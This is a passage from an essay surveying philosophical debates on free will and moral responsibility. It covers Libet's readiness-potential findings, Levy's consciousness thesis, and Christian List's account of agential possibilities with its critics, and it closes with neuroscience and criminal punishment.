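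No finding about timing would weaken these arguments. Even if awareness came a second before the readiness potential (RP), it would still have causes going back to before the person was born. For the same reason, Libet's result doesn't support them. Someone who gives up the argument from the RP and turns to Sapolsky's is making a different argument, though perhaps a better one.

Compatibilists can accept everything Sapolsky says about hormones and genes, so his version needs a further premise, which Pereboom tries to supply. Compatibilists can reply that Plum is responsible even in the first version, or that being under someone else's control is different from having ordinary causes. Most people who read about Jill and the brain scanner seemed to draw this distinction, since they saw her as unfree only when neuroscientists changed her decisions. But Pereboom would ask why it matters whether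 the causes outside Jill's control were people, and we can't tell from the readers' answers.

### Being aware of what matters

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks people are responsible for an act only when they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, a summary of his book. On his view, they do not also have to be conscious of deciding. To be responsible for giving a patient the wrong drug, a nurse would have to be conscious that it was the wrong drug, but she would not have to notice the moment her brain committed to pressing the plunger.

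Levy bases this on global workspace theory. As Caruso (2015) explains in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible*, Levy thinks that information interacts with the full range of a person's attitudes only when it is conscious, and that unconscious information produces inflexible behaviour. If the nurse's brain registered the label without her being conscious of it, her concern for the patient could not guide her response to it as it usually would. Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, notes that by conscious information Levy means information that affects behaviour and that the person can report. His view could therefore still hold if the feeling of being conscious turned out to have no effects of its own.

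According to the blog Conscious Entities, Libet's timing does not worry Levy much, because the brain can be expected to register an event, including the forming of an intention, slightly after it happens. But his view would imply that people were not responsible for what they did if they became aware of morally important facts only after the point of no return. That may happen in very fast reactions, though the nurse has much longer to become aware of such facts. Noticing something may take about a quarter of a second, so someone who lashes out when grabbed from behind may hit a friend before becoming conscious that it is a friend.

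Volkov names Nomi Arpaly, Angela Smith and George Sher as opponents of Levy's thesis. They think people can be responsible for an act that expresses what they are like, even if they are unaware of what makes it wrong. Forgetting is a hard case for Levy. Fagan discusses Bert, a father who forgot about his two young children and flew to Las Vegas straight from work, leaving them home alone for the weekend. Under Illinois law, he was guilty only if he had left them "knowingly", but the judge found him guilty anyway. Levy could hold Bert responsible for some earlier conscious choice, such as deciding not to write down which weekend he had the children, but Bert may never have made such a choice. Levy accepts that people are responsible less often than we might have thought, but many people will find it hard to believe that Bert was not responsible.

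### Freedom by degrees

In *Free will without consciousness?*, Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues (2022) review experiments that report unconscious effects on decisions, and acknowledge the methods' limitations. They argue that these effects don't threaten free will in general, but show how freedom is limited in specific circumstances. They also think researchers can test parts of the question.

If the unseen cues that swayed people's choice between two tasks only broke a tie, those people lost very little freedom. Patients would lose much more if a similar cue led them to accept a treatment they had good reason to refuse. Researchers could give people stronger and stronger reasons to resist a cue and see when it stopped working.

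Step 6 makes conscious initiation a condition that an act either meets or fails, with no degrees in between. On Mudrik and colleagues' approach, even the reading of Libet's result least favorable to free will would show only that people do not consciously control exactly when they make an unimportant movement.

### List's three requirements

Christian List rejects step 6. When Horgan asked him in *Free Will Is Real* whether free will requires consciousness, he replied that the two are conceptually distinct. His definition requires an agent to act on intentions, have alternative possibilities and have causal control over its actions. He thinks a corporation can be an agent without being conscious, though most or all agents with full free will may turn out to be conscious. Because the definition doesn't require consciousness, it is easier to defend against Libet. But it may leave out what people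 care about, since few readers who find Libet's experiment disturbing would be reassured that a corporation might have free will.

List does not dispute Libet's findings. He treats them as a challenge to causal control and responds by denying that the readiness potential is a difference-making cause. He adds that psychological causes matter even more in complex actions that involve planning.

Determinism poses a different challenge, to the requirement of alternative possibilities. Many compatibilists have defined "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had tried". In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), List argues that this is too weak. Someone with a deep obsession might be psychologically incapable of trying to do anything else, yet it could still be true that she would have done otherwise if she had tried. He thinks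 free will requires alternatives that don't depend on such a condition. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), he gives a reason from the philosopher Helen Steward. To act is to settle something that was still open, and in a deterministic world everything seems to have been settled at the start.

### How alternatives could survive determinism

List's solution is that the physical world can be deterministic while people, described as agents, are not. To see how, suppose the world is in physical state a1 or a2 on Monday morning and in b1 or b2 by noon.

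| Physical state in the morning | Ana's state in the morning | Physical state at noon | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A: weighing the fee against a lost afternoon | b1 | Agrees to take part |
| a2 | A: weighing the fee against a lost afternoon | b2 | Declines |

The physics is deterministic, because a1 always leads to b1 and a2 always leads to b2. But a1 and a2 both realise A, so Ana has the same beliefs, desires and thoughts about Thursday in both. A complete description of her as an agent would be the same in both, and from A she might either agree or decline. List calls an act agentially possible if it is consistent with the person's state and history at this level of description. Both acts are agentially possible for Ana, although her physical state allows only one.

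More formally, a set of possible histories is deterministic if any two that are the same up to some time are also the same afterwards. The physical histories (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) differ from the start, so together they form a deterministic set. Let σ be the function that takes each physical state to the agent-level state it realises, so that σ(a1) = σ(a2) = A. Applying σ to the two histories gives (A, agrees) and (A, declines), which are the same in the morning but differ at noon, so the agent-level set is not deterministic. Moving up a level can also create determinism, as in the effective information example, where grouping the states removed the randomness.

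The model shows that the two levels can differ in this way, but not that the higher level is the one that matters for free will. List has two arguments for that. One, which he takes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, is about what people mean by "can". In her example, a judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher objects that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation, including all the murderer's dispositions, he could not have. Kratzer thinks the philosopher has misunderstood, because "can" always means "can, given certain facts", and the judge was not asking about all the facts. List thinks the judge wants to know what was possible given the murderer's capacities as an agent.

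List's other argument is that economists, psychologists and other social scientists can't explain what people do without assuming that people have options. Adding or removing an option can change what a theory predicts, even if nobody chooses it. List thinks we should accept as real whatever our best theories can't do without, as physicists do with electrons, provided it is consistent with the rest of science.

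### Whether the openness is only ignorance

Many people will feel that Ana only seems to have two options because nobody has checked whether the world is in a1 or a2. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, turns this into an argument with a probability model. Applied to Ana, it might give a1 a probability of 0.3 and a2 a probability of 0.5, with the remaining 0.2 for states in which she isn't thinking about the experiment at all. If she is in A, the probability that she will agree is then

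0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

and the probability that she will decline is 0.625. She seems to have two options. But the world is always in one particular state. If that state is a1, its probability should be 1, and so should the probability that she will agree. Gebharter argues that the lower numbers could only represent what someone does not know about the physical state. In his view, List has explained how people could feel free in a deterministic world, but not how they could be free.

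Christian List replies that such objections only repeat that the physics is deterministic, which he has already granted. Indeterminism at the agent's level means that her state at that level does not fix what she will do. This is a fact about the agent and does not depend on what anyone knows. He also argues that physics need not have a privileged level at which to settle the question. With Marcus Pivato, he has shown that one can coherently describe a world with infinitely many levels and no lowest one, in which every second level is deterministic.

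He is right that the openness is not simply ignorance, since someone who knew every physical fact would still accept that A can lead to either act. But Gebharter can accept this too. Ana was in A because the world was in a1, and from a1 she was always going to agree. They disagree about which facts to hold fixed when asking what she could have done, and neither the probabilities nor the definition of A can settle that. Supposing that the world has no lowest level doesn't help much either. If some deterministic level fixes everything people do, the worry remains, whether or not there are further levels below it.

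### The wrong kind of possibility

Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, accepts much of List's account of levels and asks whether agential possibility matters for blame. In his example, Charlie and Dadi are physicists who each want to win the Nobel Prize before a rival, Afia. Each comes to believe that he can do so only by killing her, has doubts, and kills her. They have the same desires and reason the same way. The only difference is that two physical states could have realised Charlie's desire, while only one could have realised Dadi's. Charlie's other possible state would have led him to spare Afia, so on List's account he could have done otherwise and Dadi could not. Menges finds it implausible that Charlie deserves blame for the killing and Dadi does not.

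List could reply that Dadi's psychology is deterministic, and that we tend to excuse people whose psychology leaves them only one course of action. But the people we excuse are usually acting under a compulsion. Dadi has doubts, thinks it over and goes ahead, just as Charlie does. I find it hard to see why an unused physical state should matter morally, and this seems to me the most damaging objection to List's view.

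Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, points out that social scientists assume people have options in order to explain and predict behaviour, not to work out when blame is fair. The options their theories require may therefore not be the kind that responsibility requires. Similarly, Menges would first ask what kind of control would make blame fair, and then ask psychologists whether people have it. Other critics doubt that List has moved as far from older compatibilism as he thinks. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List still relies on the hypothetical kind of possibility he set out to avoid.

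Kane's problem with luck also applies here. If A includes all of Ana's reasons, then something other than her reasons distinguishes a1 from a2 and settles whether she agrees. In reply, List argues that having an option is not the same as choosing at random. When Martin Luther stood by his criticism of the Church, he could have backed down, but standing firm was the only choice he could fully endorse. This explains how a choice can be Luther's own when he does what he endorses, but it is less helpful for Ana, who might endorse either choice.

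List would accept that people lack free will in his sense if psychologists found that their mental states fully determine what they do. No discovery about neurons alone could show that people lack alternatives as he defines them. Even if a scanner could predict every choice a week ahead, both options would remain agentially possible as long as the person's psychological state did not determine the choice. Some readers will conclude that these alternatives are too easy to have. List's view also has the odd consequence that people could be unfree while doing exactly what they thought best. In the donation experiment, people's own ratings predicted nearly all of their easy choices. If the ratings had predicted every one because people's values left no other choice possible, List would have to say that they were not free.

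### Neuroscience and the criminal law

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends responsibility in his 2020 book *Mechanical Choices*. One of his targets is the neuroscientist David Eagleman, who has written that the law should always treat criminals as incapable of having acted otherwise. List (2023) replies to Moore in an article also called *Mechanical Choices*. They agree on most of what neuroscience is supposed to threaten. Moore distinguishes four challenges:

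- Prior physical states determine everything people do.
- Conscious choices are by-products of brain events and do not cause actions. This is the challenge that people associate with Libet.
- People are nothing more than collections of cells and molecules.
- People do not know their own minds well enough to choose responsibly.

Libet's challenge is least convincing for planned crimes. A burglar who watches a house for a week has a conscious distal intention long before any RP. The challenge is more convincing for a punch thrown in anger, but the Berlin game suggests that even then the person might have been able to stop after the RP had begun.

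List and Moore disagree mainly about determinism. Moore thinks an offender could have done otherwise if he would have acted differently had he chosen to, and would have chosen to had he wanted to badly enough. The second condition is meant to excuse people such as severe addicts, who might badly want to stop and still be unable to choose to. List objects that both conditions can be true of someone who could never have wanted anything else. In a deterministic world, the universe might have had to start differently for him to have wanted something else. List doubts that anyone could deserve punishment on this basis, though he admits that compatibilists like Moore will not share the intuition behind his objection.

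Moore is a retributivist and List is not, even though List thinks people have more freedom than Moore does. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, and that it is good in itself when they do. List replies that it is wrong to harm people on purpose unless the harm is necessary for something important enough. Punishment often is not necessary, because there are other ways to deter crime or compensate victims. He also worries that retributive ideas encourage harsh prison systems, although he accepts that retributivists need not support them. The United States imprisons 505 people per 100,000, compared with 67 in Germany and 57 in Norway.

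Pereboom and Caruso also reject retribution, but partly because they reject the kind of responsibility it assumes. They compare dangerous offenders to people with an infectious disease. Society may confine them while they are a danger to others, and should help them recover, but nobody has to think that they deserve to be confined. List sees the appeal of this, but he wants offenders to admit responsibility, apologise, compensate their victims or do community service. He aims to repair relations between people, which requires treating the offender as someone who ought to have acted otherwise.

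Menges points out that different ways of holding people responsible may require different kinds of control. Owing someone an apology plausibly requires less control than deserving years in prison. If so, List's alternatives might be too weak to justify the punishments that Moore defends but strong enough for the system List prefers. Charlie and Dadi would still be a problem for List, because they seem to owe Afia's family the same apology.
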